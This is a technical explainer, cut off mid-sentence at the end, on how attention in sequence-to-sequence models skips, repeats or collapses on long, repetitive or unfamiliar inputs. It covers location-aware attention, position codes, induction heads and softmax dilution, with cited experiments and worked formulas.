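# Skipping, repetition and attention collapse in sequence-to-sequence models on unfamiliar inputs

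## How attention aligns output with input, and three ways it fails

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, usually of a different length. It might translate an English sentence into French, transcribe a recording or turn a line of text into speech. Most of these models use a mechanism called attention to determine which part of the input each piece of output should come from. Attention does this well on inputs like those in the training data, but on other inputs the models may leave words out, say them twice or produce gibberish. The problem persists in newer designs. *RobustSpeechFlow* (2026), a paper on training speech synthesisers, describes skipped and repeated words as still common on long or unfamiliar text.

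The usual explanation for these errors is that attention settled on the wrong part of the input. *Robust Sequence-to-Sequence Acoustic Modeling with Stepwise Monotonic Attention for Neural TTS* (He, Deng and He, 2019) attributes many of them in speech synthesis to such misalignment. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) adds a second cause, which is that the models build each piece of output on their own earlier output, so one mistake can cause others. The two causes are hard for a listener to tell apart because both can produce the same repeated word.

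### Encoder, decoder and attention weights

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the whole input and turns it into a list of vectors, $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one for each input position. A position may be a word, a phoneme (a single speech sound) or a short slice of audio, and its vector describes it and its surroundings. The decoder then produces the output one step at a time. Early neural translation systems gave the decoder a single vector for the whole sentence, however long. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this bottleneck made translations of long sentences worse, so they gave the decoder the full list of vectors, with a new set of weights at every step.

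Their method comes down to three formulas. Before output step $i$ the decoder has a state $s_{i-1}$, a vector that carries information about the output so far. A small network $a$ compares this state with each encoder vector and returns a score:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

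The context vector is the sum of the encoder vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Suppose there are five input positions, and the third scores 3 while the others score 0. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^0$ is 1, the third position gets a weight of 20.1/24.1, or 0.83, and each of the others gets about 0.04. The context vector is then mostly $h_3$. If all five positions score the same, whatever that score is, each weight is 0.2 and the context vector is the average of $h_1$ to $h_5$.

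The decoder computes the next output from the context vector, its own state and the previous output. The scoring network learns useful weights without being given correct ones in training, because useful weights make the right output easier to predict. *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2015) applied the same formulas to speech, where the input has thousands of audio frames instead of dozens of words.

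The decoder must also predict when to stop, because it has the whole input available from the first step and never runs out of it. For this reason, attention models have an extra output symbol, the end-of-sequence token, that marks the end of the output (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023, *End-to-End Speech Recognition*). Tacotron 2, a 2018 speech synthesis model that later experiments often take as their baseline, instead estimates at every step the probability that the current frame of sound is the last, and stops when the estimate passes 0.5 (Mehta, Székely and colleagues, 2021, *Neural HMMs are all you need (for high-quality attention-free TTS)*). A decoder that has to predict the end can stop too early or never stop at all (Battenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition*).

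In teacher forcing, the decoder receives the correct earlier output at each training step, even when it would have predicted something else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this lets a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, train on all output steps at once, with a mask that hides later output from each step. In actual use there is no correct output to supply, so the decoder continues from what it has already generated. Tan and colleagues use the established term exposure bias for this mismatch. During training the decoder never had to continue from its own mistakes, and in use they can accumulate quickly.

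### Reading an alignment matrix

The attention weights form an alignment matrix, with one row for each output step and one column for each input position. The invented example below shows a synthesiser speaking "please call me back tomorrow" in eight steps, with weights rounded to one decimal. Real systems take phonemes or characters as input and produce far more frames. Tacotron 2, for example, produces 80 per second.

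| Output step | 1 please | 2 call | 3 me | 4 back | 5 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | **0.8** |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | **0.9** |

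The largest weight in each row gives the path (1,1,2,3,3,4,5,5), which stays close to the diagonal. A number that occurs twice in succession is harmless because it only means that the word lasts two steps.

He and colleagues, who later tested a form of attention built on this idea, start from how a person reads aloud: in the original order, one short stretch at a time, with every sound spoken. They derive three conditions for a correct alignment in speech synthesis. Locality means that each output frame aligns with a single input token. Monotonicity means that the aligned position never moves backwards. Completeness means that every input token aligns with some output frame. Each failure in the five-word sentence breaks a different condition.

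| Attention | Speech produced | Failure | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,2,4,4,5,5) | please call back tomorrow | skipping | completeness |
| (1,2,3,2,3,4,5) | please call me call me back tomorrow | repetition | monotonicity |
| 0.2 everywhere | gibberish | attention collapse | locality |

The skip leaves a well-formed sentence, so a listener without the text would not notice it. In the collapse, the context vector is the average of all five words at every step, so the decoder gets no information from it about which word comes next.

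A path that ends after "back" breaks completeness even though every step up to that point was right. A path that stays on "me" for three hundred frames before moving on breaks none of the three conditions, because they don't limit how long a sound may last. Punctuation is an awkward case for completeness, since a comma often has no sound of its own, but He and colleagues found that the encoder and decoder adapt to this. The conditions apply only to the attention weights, so a decoder may still mispronounce a word even when its attention is squarely on it.

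### Why translation and recognition need looser conditions

Languages order their words differently, so a translation model's attention must be able to move backwards through the source. Bahdanau and colleagues show this with "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne" in French. Their model aligned "zone" with "Area", jumping over two words, and then went back one word at a time. This path through the source positions, (3,2,1), is correct in translation but would be a fault in speech synthesis. A translation model also can't always attend to only one source word at a time. To translate "the" in "the man" as "l'", it has to look at both English words, because the French article depends on the noun.

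A translation should still express the full meaning of the source, although some source words may have no counterpart of their own. Attention weights are also a less reliable guide to alignment in translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares them with the output of a conventional word-alignment program and warns that attention may settle on alignments that match neither the program's nor human intuition.

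Speech recognition keeps the order of the input, but here the input is sound and the output is text. Recordings contain pauses, which a correct transcript leaves out. *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments* (2017) plots alignments in which gaps in the path correspond to silences that the model effectively ignored. Completeness therefore applies only to speech, and a gap in the matrix during silence is not an error.

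The names of these failures vary by field. Skipping is called "deletion" in speech recognition and "omission" or "under-translation" in translation, where repetition is called "over-translation". Papers also define "hallucination" differently. *AlignDPO* (Zhou, Turbitt et al., 2026) includes omissions and repetitions along with invented words, whereas *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Wang, Durmuş et al., 2026) treats skips separately and reserves the word for long runs of substituted and inserted words.

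### Cross-attention and decoder-only models

Attention from the decoder to the encoder's vectors is called cross-attention. In a transformer, the decoder supplies a "query", which takes the place of $s_{i-1}$ in the formulas, and the encoder supplies "keys" to score it against and "values" to average. Transformers also compute attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. A transformer therefore has many alignment matrices, and most of them need not look like an alignment.

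In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of attention in an encoder-decoder transformer: self-attention within the input, self-attention within the output, and cross-attention from output to input. A decoder-only model, now the dominant design for large language models, handles all three with a single self-attention over the input and output as one sequence. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes an encoder-decoder language model that falls between the two designs, merging the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one operation.

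A decoder-only speech synthesiser attends to one sequence, made up of the text followed by the audio generated so far, and each head's weights sum to one over both. Attention can therefore shift from the text to the model's own earlier sound, which cross-attention alone does not allow. Researchers obtain an alignment matrix by extracting the block of weights from audio to text. In a few heads this block shows a diagonal, although the architecture does not enforce one. Wang and colleagues found these alignment heads in Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2, two recent open-weight synthesisers. Zhou and colleagues scored all 336 heads of their own model (14 layers of 24), and exactly three met their threshold for a near-monotonic alignment.

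They scored the heads under teacher forcing, because errors in free-running generation would have corrupted the attention matrices. Before further tuning, the weights in these heads were somewhat more spread out in free-running generation than under teacher forcing (an average entropy of 1.01 against 0.94). In the version tuned for better alignment, they were more concentrated in free-running generation (0.48 against 0.64). A clean diagonal under teacher forcing is therefore weak evidence of how attention behaves when the model generates freely.

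### Models with a built-in order

Some models cannot move backwards. The oldest kind is the hidden Markov model, which passes through a chain of states as it produces output. Mehta and colleagues replaced the attention in Tacotron 2 with such a chain. Instead of attention weights, the model uses a single whole number, the current state, which either stays the same or rises by one at each frame. This design guarantees all three conditions, because each frame belongs to one state, the chain runs from left to right, and it allows no jumps.

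Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a speech recognition method that gives every audio frame one label, either a letter or a "blank". Merging identical neighbouring labels and then deleting the blanks gives the text. With a dash for the blank, the ten frames "s – – e e – e e – –" yield "see", and the blank in the middle keeps the two e's apart. CTC chooses each label independently of the others, which is a strong simplification. A transducer instead takes the earlier text into account. It can output several letters or none at a frame, and it moves to the next frame when it outputs a blank. In training, both methods add up the probabilities of all valid left-to-right paths. Both finish when the audio does, so neither needs an end-of-sequence token.

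A fixed order does not prevent every failure. A CTC model, even without attention, can delete a spoken word by labelling all its frames as blank. These designs are also still in use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of speech recognition systems, listed 86 models on 27 March 2026, and the open-source ones include CTC models, transducers and several kinds of attention-based decoder.

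### What counts as unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input differs from the training data in some way, and how it differs matters. The simplest difference is length. Chorowski and colleagues trained on recordings mostly shorter than five seconds, then joined up to fifteen of them into one test input. Wang and colleagues gave their synthesisers transcripts of customer-support calls, the longest over 2,400 words.

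Repetitive input is a separate difficulty, because an attention score that depends only on content is nearly the same for two similar fragments, wherever they appear in the input. To separate the effects of repetition from those of length, Chorowski and colleagues built two test sets, one by joining copies of the same recording and the other by joining different recordings.

Other inputs are of ordinary length but have odd content or come from another domain. Zhou and colleagues collected tongue twisters, spelled-out postcodes and phone numbers, and conversational speech full of false starts. Test sets often mix different kinds of unfamiliar input. The 292 hard sentences that He and colleagues used were long, complex or semantically abnormal, with 31 words on average, so we cannot tell from a total error count which property caused the errors.

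In speech recognition, a distant microphone, background noise or an accent can make a recording unfamiliar to the model. Battenberg and colleagues compared CTC, a transducer and an attention model on such speech and traced much of the attention model's error rate to noisy recordings. On one silent clip, CTC and the transducer correctly returned nothing, while the attention model produced "i want to get to get to get to" and continued repeating itself.

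## Why attention loses its position in long or repetitive inputs

An attention model can also fail on clean, familiar speech if the recording is much longer than those in training or contains the same phrase twice. This happens because the attention score depends on the content of an encoder vector, not its position.

Suppose a synthesiser is reading "call me back then call me later" and has just finished "then". It needs the second "call" next, but the first matches just as well. If both score 3 and the other five words score 0, each "call" gets a weight of 0.44. The decoder will probably still say "call", since the context vector consists mostly of that word. But it may then continue from the wrong place, because the first "call me" leads to "back" and the second to "later". If attention follows the first copy, the listener hears "call me back" again. The same tie at the start of the sentence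 could make the decoder go from "call me" to "later", skipping four words.

In practice, encoder vectors are rarely identical. A recurrent encoder, which reads the input step by step in both directions, mixes some of the surrounding context into each vector, so the vector for the second "call" also contains some information about "then". Chorowski and colleagues expected this to help only to a limited extent, because a vector can hold only a limited amount of context.

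### Joined recordings and the content-only model

Their experiment used TIMIT, a corpus of short English recordings marked with the time of every phoneme. On the ordinary test recordings, a model that used only content scores had a phoneme error rate (word error rate computed on phonemes) of 18.7%. To the researchers' surprise, it also kept its place when a group of sounds occurred twice in one recording, so it must have had some source of information about its position.

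To test the model on joined recordings, the researchers fed the decoder the correct phonemes and checked only where the attention went. They counted a phoneme as aligned if 90% of its attention weight fell within its true time span, extended by 20 frames on each side. The content-only model handled up to about 120 phonemes when the input was one recording repeated, and about 150 when it consisted of different recordings. In the failures the researchers examined, it aligned roughly the first 40 phonemes, jumped to the end of the recording and cycled over the last 10.

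Chorowski and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to track its approximate position in the recording, and that this tracking failed beyond the lengths in its training data. The explanation fits a result with the phrase "Michael colored" repeated seven times. The model could attend only to frames within 75 of its expected position, a window wide enough to include neighbouring copies. Attention followed the first two copies cleanly and began to mix them up from the third, whereas similar content alone should have caused confusion from the start.

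The team inferred the tracker's existence from the pattern of errors and did not look for it inside the network. The experiment does rule out the decoder's own mistakes as the cause, because attention went wrong while the decoder was receiving the correct earlier output.

### Adding the previous position to the score

The remedy was to give the scoring network the attention weights from the previous step. A set of trained filters $F$ slides over those weights, and the result enters the score:

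$$f_i = F * \alpha_{i-1}$$

$$e_{ij} = w^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + V h_j + U f_{ij} + b)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, and $w$, $b$, $W$, $V$ and $U$ are trained vectors and matrices. Without the term $U f_{ij}$, the formula gives the content-only score. The model had ten filters, each 201 frames wide, so $f_{ij}$ holds ten numbers that describe how the previous weights were distributed around position $j$. For instance, a filter can respond strongly just to the right of the previous focus, wherever that focus is in the recording. If the new term raises the score of the second "call" from 3 to 5 in the example above, its weight rises from 0.44 to 0.86, and the weight of the first "call" falls to 0.12.

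Location-aware attention lowered the error rate on ordinary recordings to 18.0% and aligned sequences of up to 200 phonemes. When it failed, it stopped selecting any particular frames, and almost no phonemes aligned, even at the start. The researchers attributed this to the many irrelevant frames in a long recording, each of which receives a little of the attention weight.

Sharpening and windowing both change how attention works during decoding. Sharpening either multiplies all scores by a constant greater than one before the softmax or keeps only the highest-scoring frames. Windowing limits attention to a stretch of frames around the median of the previous weights. Sharpening helped the location-aware model but did little for the content-only model, perhaps because the content-only model's attention was already sharp but in the wrong place. Windowing helped both models, and with it the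 location-aware model aligned nearly all the joined recordings.

The models then had to produce the phonemes themselves. The content-only model failed on long inputs even with a narrow window. The location-aware models transcribed up to 11 joined recordings, with an error rate of about 20% when the window was wide. On ordinary recordings, sharpening attention to only the single best frame raised the location-aware model's error rate from 18.0% to 22.3%, while a window of 150 frames on each side left it unchanged.

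Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, tested attention mechanisms on an artificial task for which the correct alignment is known at every step. The input is a three-bit string followed by the names of lookup tables, and the model applies the tables in turn and writes down each result. If table t1 turns 000 into 110 and t2 turns 110 into 100, the input "000 t1 t2" should give "000 110 100". They trained recurrent encoder-decoder models on up to four tables. The best of the standard attention mechanisms solved every new problem of that size, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the input was three tokens longer.

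The replacement proposed by Dubois and colleagues can compute the centre of attention by adding a whole number of steps to the previous centre. On longer inputs, its output was correct up to the point where it stopped, but it often stopped too soon despite the better alignment. Dubois and colleagues suspect that another learned counter, in the decoder, makes the end-of-sequence token more likely once the output is longer than any in training. On harder versions of the task, with the tables in reverse order or with irrelevant tables at the start, even a mixture of location and content attention solved at most 40% of problems with one extra table and 5% with two.

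### Position codes in transformers

A transformer has no recurrent network that could count steps. Attention on its own treats the input as an unordered collection, so designers usually add position codes. An absolute code assigns each position its own vector, which the model adds to the vector of the token at that position. The original transformer computes these vectors from sine and cosine waves, so it can produce a code for any position. But a model trained only on positions up to 500 has never learned how to use the code for position 600.

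Relative codes put the distance between two positions into the score instead. One such method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$e_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j - m(i-j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $m$ a fixed slope for each head. Another method, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. A distance of three then has the same effect at the start of the input as at the end, although the model may not have seen very long distances in training. Both methods suit attention within one sequence, but in cross-attention the difference $i-j$ means little because the fiftieth word of a transcript has no particular connection with the fiftieth frame of audio.

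In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) show that an ordinary encoder-decoder transformer can depend heavily on the lengths it was trained on. They trained one to copy strings of 11 to 15 zeros and ones. It correctly copied every new string in that range, 62.6% of the shorter ones and none of those with 16 to 20 symbols. They also trained English–Czech translation models, each on sentences from one range of lengths, and output length followed the training range. A model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long for the shortest sentences. Variš and Bojar did not examine attention, so the models may have lost track of their position in the input or may simply have learned how long an output should be. Training examples made by joining shorter sentences worked about as well as genuinely long ones, except when the pieces were very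 short.

*A Simplified Fully Quantized Transformer for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (Bie, Venkitesh and colleagues, 2019) compared speech transformer decoders with and without sinusoidal position codes. Adding the codes raised the word error rate on clean speech from 5.6% to 6.0% and the deletion rate from 0.7% to 1.3%. The researchers traced this to transcripts longer than any in training, for which the model's output was too short.

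Without sinusoidal codes, the decoder lost its place when a phrase recurred. In one recording, the words "I speak of her as regards the nobleness of her" occur twice, first about a woman's soul and then about her body. The models without the codes skipped the passage between the two copies, and attention plots show their weight split between both places in the audio, much as in the "call me" example. The model with the codes transcribed the recording without error. Bie and colleagues suggest that the decoder skips ahead because the shorter path has a higher probability. They present the link between repeated phrases and skipping as a hypothesis and illustrate it with this one recording.

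Modern recognisers may also learn position from cues that nobody designed. Swietojanski, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings*, studied a transformer trained on speech cut into segments. The encoder vectors at the edges of a segment are recognisable because they have context on only one side, and the decoder had come to rely on them to track its position. The researchers removed this cue by encoding the same segments as part of the continuous recording, which gave every vector full context. On a test set of talks, the word error rate rose from 5.1% to 295%. (It can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.) The decoder had difficulty producing the end-of-sequence token and transcribed the same stretches repeatedly.

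The new vectors were no worse in themselves. When the decoder only ranked transcripts proposed by a CTC component, they reduced the error rate from 5.8% to 5.4%. The team then retrained the model in several ways:

| Training | Word error rate without edge cues |
|---|---|
| Original segments | 295% |
| Joined segments, up to two and a half minutes | 295% |
| Joined segments and absolute position codes | 145% |
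| Joined segments and surrounding audio | 40.3% |
| All of these changes | 5.0% |

The codes restart in each segment, so they never exceed the range used in training. They helped much less when the model could still use the edges as an easier cue during training. Longer training examples alone made no difference, since they have edges too. This is firmer evidence than the TIMIT experiment because Swietojanski and colleagues removed the suspected cue directly while keeping the speech and the segment boundaries the same.

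### Copying by lookup

Language models have a well-studied way of finding their place by content. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as an attention head that, after a sequence containing A followed by B, makes B more likely when A appears again. An earlier head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. When A appears again, the induction head attends to B, whose vector records that A came before it, and copies B. This works at any distance and for sequences the model has never seen. The match becomes ambiguous when A has already occurred twice with different successors.

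Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, found signs of a longer version of this lookup. They trained decoder-only transformers to copy random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Models with RoPE did much worse on the longer strings than those with ALiBi or no positional encoding. Models with Hard-ALiBi did best, copying 1,000-letter strings almost perfectly. In Hard-ALiBi, some heads attend only to the last few tokens, while the others attend to the whole context without position information.

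The researchers then inserted duplicate stretches into the strings. The Hard-ALiBi model's accuracy held steady for duplicates of up to four tokens and fell from five tokens on, which suggests that it finds its place by matching roughly the last five tokens. Random strings rarely contain duplicates long enough to cause this problem. In a string of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $D$, the probability that some stretch of $n$ letters occurs twice is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. For 1,000 letters, an alphabet of 26 and stretches of five, this bound is 8.4%. Repetition is far more common in ordinary language, as the passage about the soul and the body shows.

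A model that copies long random strings well may still fail on repetitive ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings of up to 40 tokens in which no token occurred twice, and the models copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings consisted of only two different tokens, the models failed to copy strings longer than those in training.

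Repetition can cause a model to fail even at lengths it has trained on. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them containing runs of the same letter, and tested them just below that limit. The table gives the percentage of strings that each model copied without error, including the end marker, averaged over three training runs. The decoder received the correct earlier output throughout.

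| Position information | Random letters | Runs averaging about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Sinusoidal codes | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Rotated values | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Relative codes did best among the standard methods on moderately repetitive strings, but none of the methods could handle a string of one repeated letter. The source letters in such a string all have the same value vector $v$, so attention over them returns $\sum_j \alpha_j v = v$ if the weights sum to one. RoPE and ALiBi change how the weight is divided among the letters, which doesn't affect this result. Some information about position can still come through the weight on special tokens, such as the start token.

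Guo and colleagues also prove that rounding each sum to a fixed precision limits models with no position codes or with some versions of ALiBi. After a long enough run, one more identical letter does not change the prediction at all, just as adding 1 to 1,000 changes nothing if only three significant digits are kept. A model that has copied the last letter correctly must therefore produce another one instead of stopping.

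Their own method, in the last row of the table, rotates the value vectors according to position. The rotations repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions, so together they distinguish 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a length of 5,000 and collapsed on random strings just beyond 5,005, which is good evidence that the models were using the rotations to track position. When the researchers rotated the queries and keys instead, the model did not copy any 2,000-letter string exactly. On strings of one repeated letter, it got every letter right but never predicted the end of the string.

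Large language models make similar mistakes. Guo and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found that models that copied random strings almost perfectly sometimes ran on or stopped early when copying repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. The cause may be the same as in the small models, but the researchers did not trace it inside the large ones.

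### Induction heads in speech recognition

SLAM-ASR is a speech recognition design that joins an existing speech encoder to an existing language model. Only the projector, a small network between them, is trained. It turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take as input in place of text. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, asked how a language model never trained on sound can transcribe it. They concluded that the model treats the speech as the first occurrence of a sequence and the transcript as the second. After the model writes a word, an induction head finds the matching stretch of speech and attends to what follows it.

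To identify these heads, the researchers gave three language models a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They then prevented the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to the speech. The table shows the resulting word error rates as ranges over three training runs.

| Language model | All heads active | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
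|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so the damage is specific to induction heads. The damage varies considerably between models, partly because ten heads are about 5% of the heads in Gemma but under 2% in the other two models. Other heads also matter, since induction heads made up only 33% to 40% of the 3% of heads whose removal hurt recognition most.

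Fedorchenko and Alumäe also tried strengthening the induction heads on noisy audio by multiplying their output by 1.5. The average word error rate fell from 41.9% to 39.9% with Llama and from 39.6% to 38.5% with Ministral, but rose slightly with Gemma. Nearly all the gain came with the loudest background chatter, where the unmodified models inserted the most words.

These results show that SLAM-ASR models need induction heads for ordinary recognition. They don't show whether the same heads cause skipping or repetition, because the experiments varied the noise and did not test unusually long recordings or repeated phrases. A head that looks for the last word or phrase could plausibly match the wrong copy, and the transcript would then jump ahead or go back. The copying experiments and the attention plots from Bie and colleagues make this a reasonable guess, but it is untested in SLAM-ASR.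 *Beyond Transcription* (2025) examines a recogniser while it is repeating itself. It reports that cross-attention loses its connection with the audio as the loop begins, and that intervening in cross-attention works better than intervening in self-attention.

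## Why attention spreads over too much of the input

Attention can also fail by spreading too widely rather than by going to the wrong place. The location-aware recogniser of Chorowski and colleagues lost its focus on long inputs made by joining recordings, apparently because the softmax gave a little weight to each of the many irrelevant frames. It did slightly better on one recording repeated than on different recordings joined together. This fits the explanation, because stray weight in a repeated recording falls on similar sounds.

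The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose one of $L$ input positions matches and scores $s$, while the others all score 0. The match gets the weight

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + L - 1}$$

As the input grows, $e^s$ stays the same but the denominator does not.

| Score of the match | 50 positions | 500 positions | 5,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
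| 9.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

If the right position scores 5 and the other 4,999 score 0, the context vector is 3% the right vector and 97% the average of the others. To give the right position a weight of $w$ among $L$ positions, its score must be $s = \ln(L-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, so each tenfold increase in length raises the required score by about 2.3. In real inputs the other positions do not all score 0, and near matches take the most weight from the right one. A single position with a score of 4 adds as much to the denominator as 55 positions with a score of 0.

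### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no softmax with bounded scores can escape this. Let all scores lie within a range of width $\delta$, and let $\theta$ be the temperature, a positive number that divides the scores before the softmax. A lower temperature makes attention sharper. Every weight then satisfies

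$$\frac{1}{L}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le \alpha_j \le \frac{1}{L}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

The upper limit comes from giving position $j$ the highest possible score and every term in the denominator the lowest. Neither $\delta$ nor $\theta$ depends on $L$, so all weights shrink in proportion to $1/L$.

The paper then shows that a transformer's attention scores are bounded if it has a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and attention over the whole input. Attention only averages vectors, so a longer input cannot push them outside a fixed region. The proof uses the finite vocabulary only to keep the inputs within bounds, so it should also apply to audio features. It does not cover ALiBi, because ALiBi's penalty grows without limit as distance increases.

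The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular head will fail. On a code sample of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of the language model Gemma 2B had an average score range of 5.7, which limits any one token to about 0.07 of the weight. The widest range was 14.8, and if it stayed that wide, the limit would only start to matter beyond about 2.6 million tokens.

Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. As the sets grew, its weights became nearly uniform and its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the weights were spread out raised accuracy on the two larger sizes only slightly, to 57.7% and 14.0%.

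Dilution may not be the whole explanation. With thousands of items, the best few lie close together, and the head may give the wrong one the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separates the two problems on the same task. One network compared the items inside the attention layer and then added up the results with a soft count. Its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. With the same trained weights but a temperature of zero, so that only the best-scoring candidates counted, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size, which shows that the soft count alone caused the drop. Ordinary softmax networks also had scoring errors of a few thousandths of the range, which are harmless among 16 items but can change the answer among thousands. A temperature of zero cannot correct those errors. Mohsenvand's full design avoids both problems, but it stores a state for every pair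 of items and its computation grows with the cube of their number, so thousands of audio frames would require a lot of memory and computation.

### Dilution in a language model

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a query and a collection of 256 documents, and to output the code of the document that answers the query. On web search queries, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, but 0.2% of the time from 10,000 documents (roughly a million tokens).

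As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 at the layer where the model begins to settle on its answer. The total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a vector of fairly normal size that came almost entirely from the wrong documents.

The scores themselves also got worse. With 2,500 documents, at least one head in that layer gave the correct document the highest score for 51% of queries. With 10,000 documents, this fell to 8%.

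### Scaling the scores with length

Since the score needed for focus grows with $\ln L$, one remedy is to make the scores grow at the same rate. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $c \ln L$, where $c$ is a trained number for each head. The weight of the single match becomes

$$w = \frac{L^{cs}}{L^{cs} + L - 1}$$

The match's weight approaches 1 as the input grows if $cs$ is greater than 1, and approaches 0 if $cs$ is less than 1. A match therefore needs a score above $1/c$ to keep its weight on long inputs, and this threshold doesn't depend on length. With $c = 1/\ln 50$, scores are unchanged at 50 positions. At 5,000 positions, a match with a score of 5 then has a weight of 0.91, compared with 0.03 without scaling. The weight of a match with a score of 3 still falls, from 0.29 at 50 positions to 0.12 at 5,000.

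Nakanishi trained models of 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. Models with scaling did so fairly reliably in texts up to about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard model, because all models ran with an altered RoPE setting that made the standard one worse even on short texts. Models that had scaling added only after training improved much less.

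In the document search, scaling raised the success rate with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Gollapudi and colleagues also tried keeping only the 256 documents that scored highest in an earlier layer, which raised it to 18.8%. A conventional search system built from the same language model reached 20.2%. Scaling and filtering reduce the competition in quite different ways, and each closed most of the gap with the conventional system, which is good evidence that dilution caused most of that gap. Even with scaling, the correct document received only 0.019 of the attention weight in the layer they examined, up from 0.0018.

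The best multiplier does not always grow with $\ln L$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that it depends on how many competitors score close to the maximum. Let $N(t)$ be the number of positions within $t$ of the highest score, including the top one. The multiplier should be of the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

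If 4,999 positions all score 5 below the best, $\Lambda$ is $\ln(5000)/5 = 1.7$, and multiplying the scores by this value gives the best position about half the weight. If ten of those positions score only 0.5 below the best, $\Lambda$ rises to 4.8. A multiplier far below $\Lambda$ gives the leading positions almost equal weights, while one far above it puts nearly all the weight on a single position.

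When Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than those in its training, the best multiplier grew roughly with the square of $\ln L$ or slightly faster. The multipliers that a small GPT model learned for itself grew more slowly, roughly with the square root of $\ln L$. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that heads with different tasks spread their attention at different rates as the context grows, so one rule may not suit a whole model.

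### Cutting off low scores

Another approach replaces the softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use one called entmax, which in their version computes

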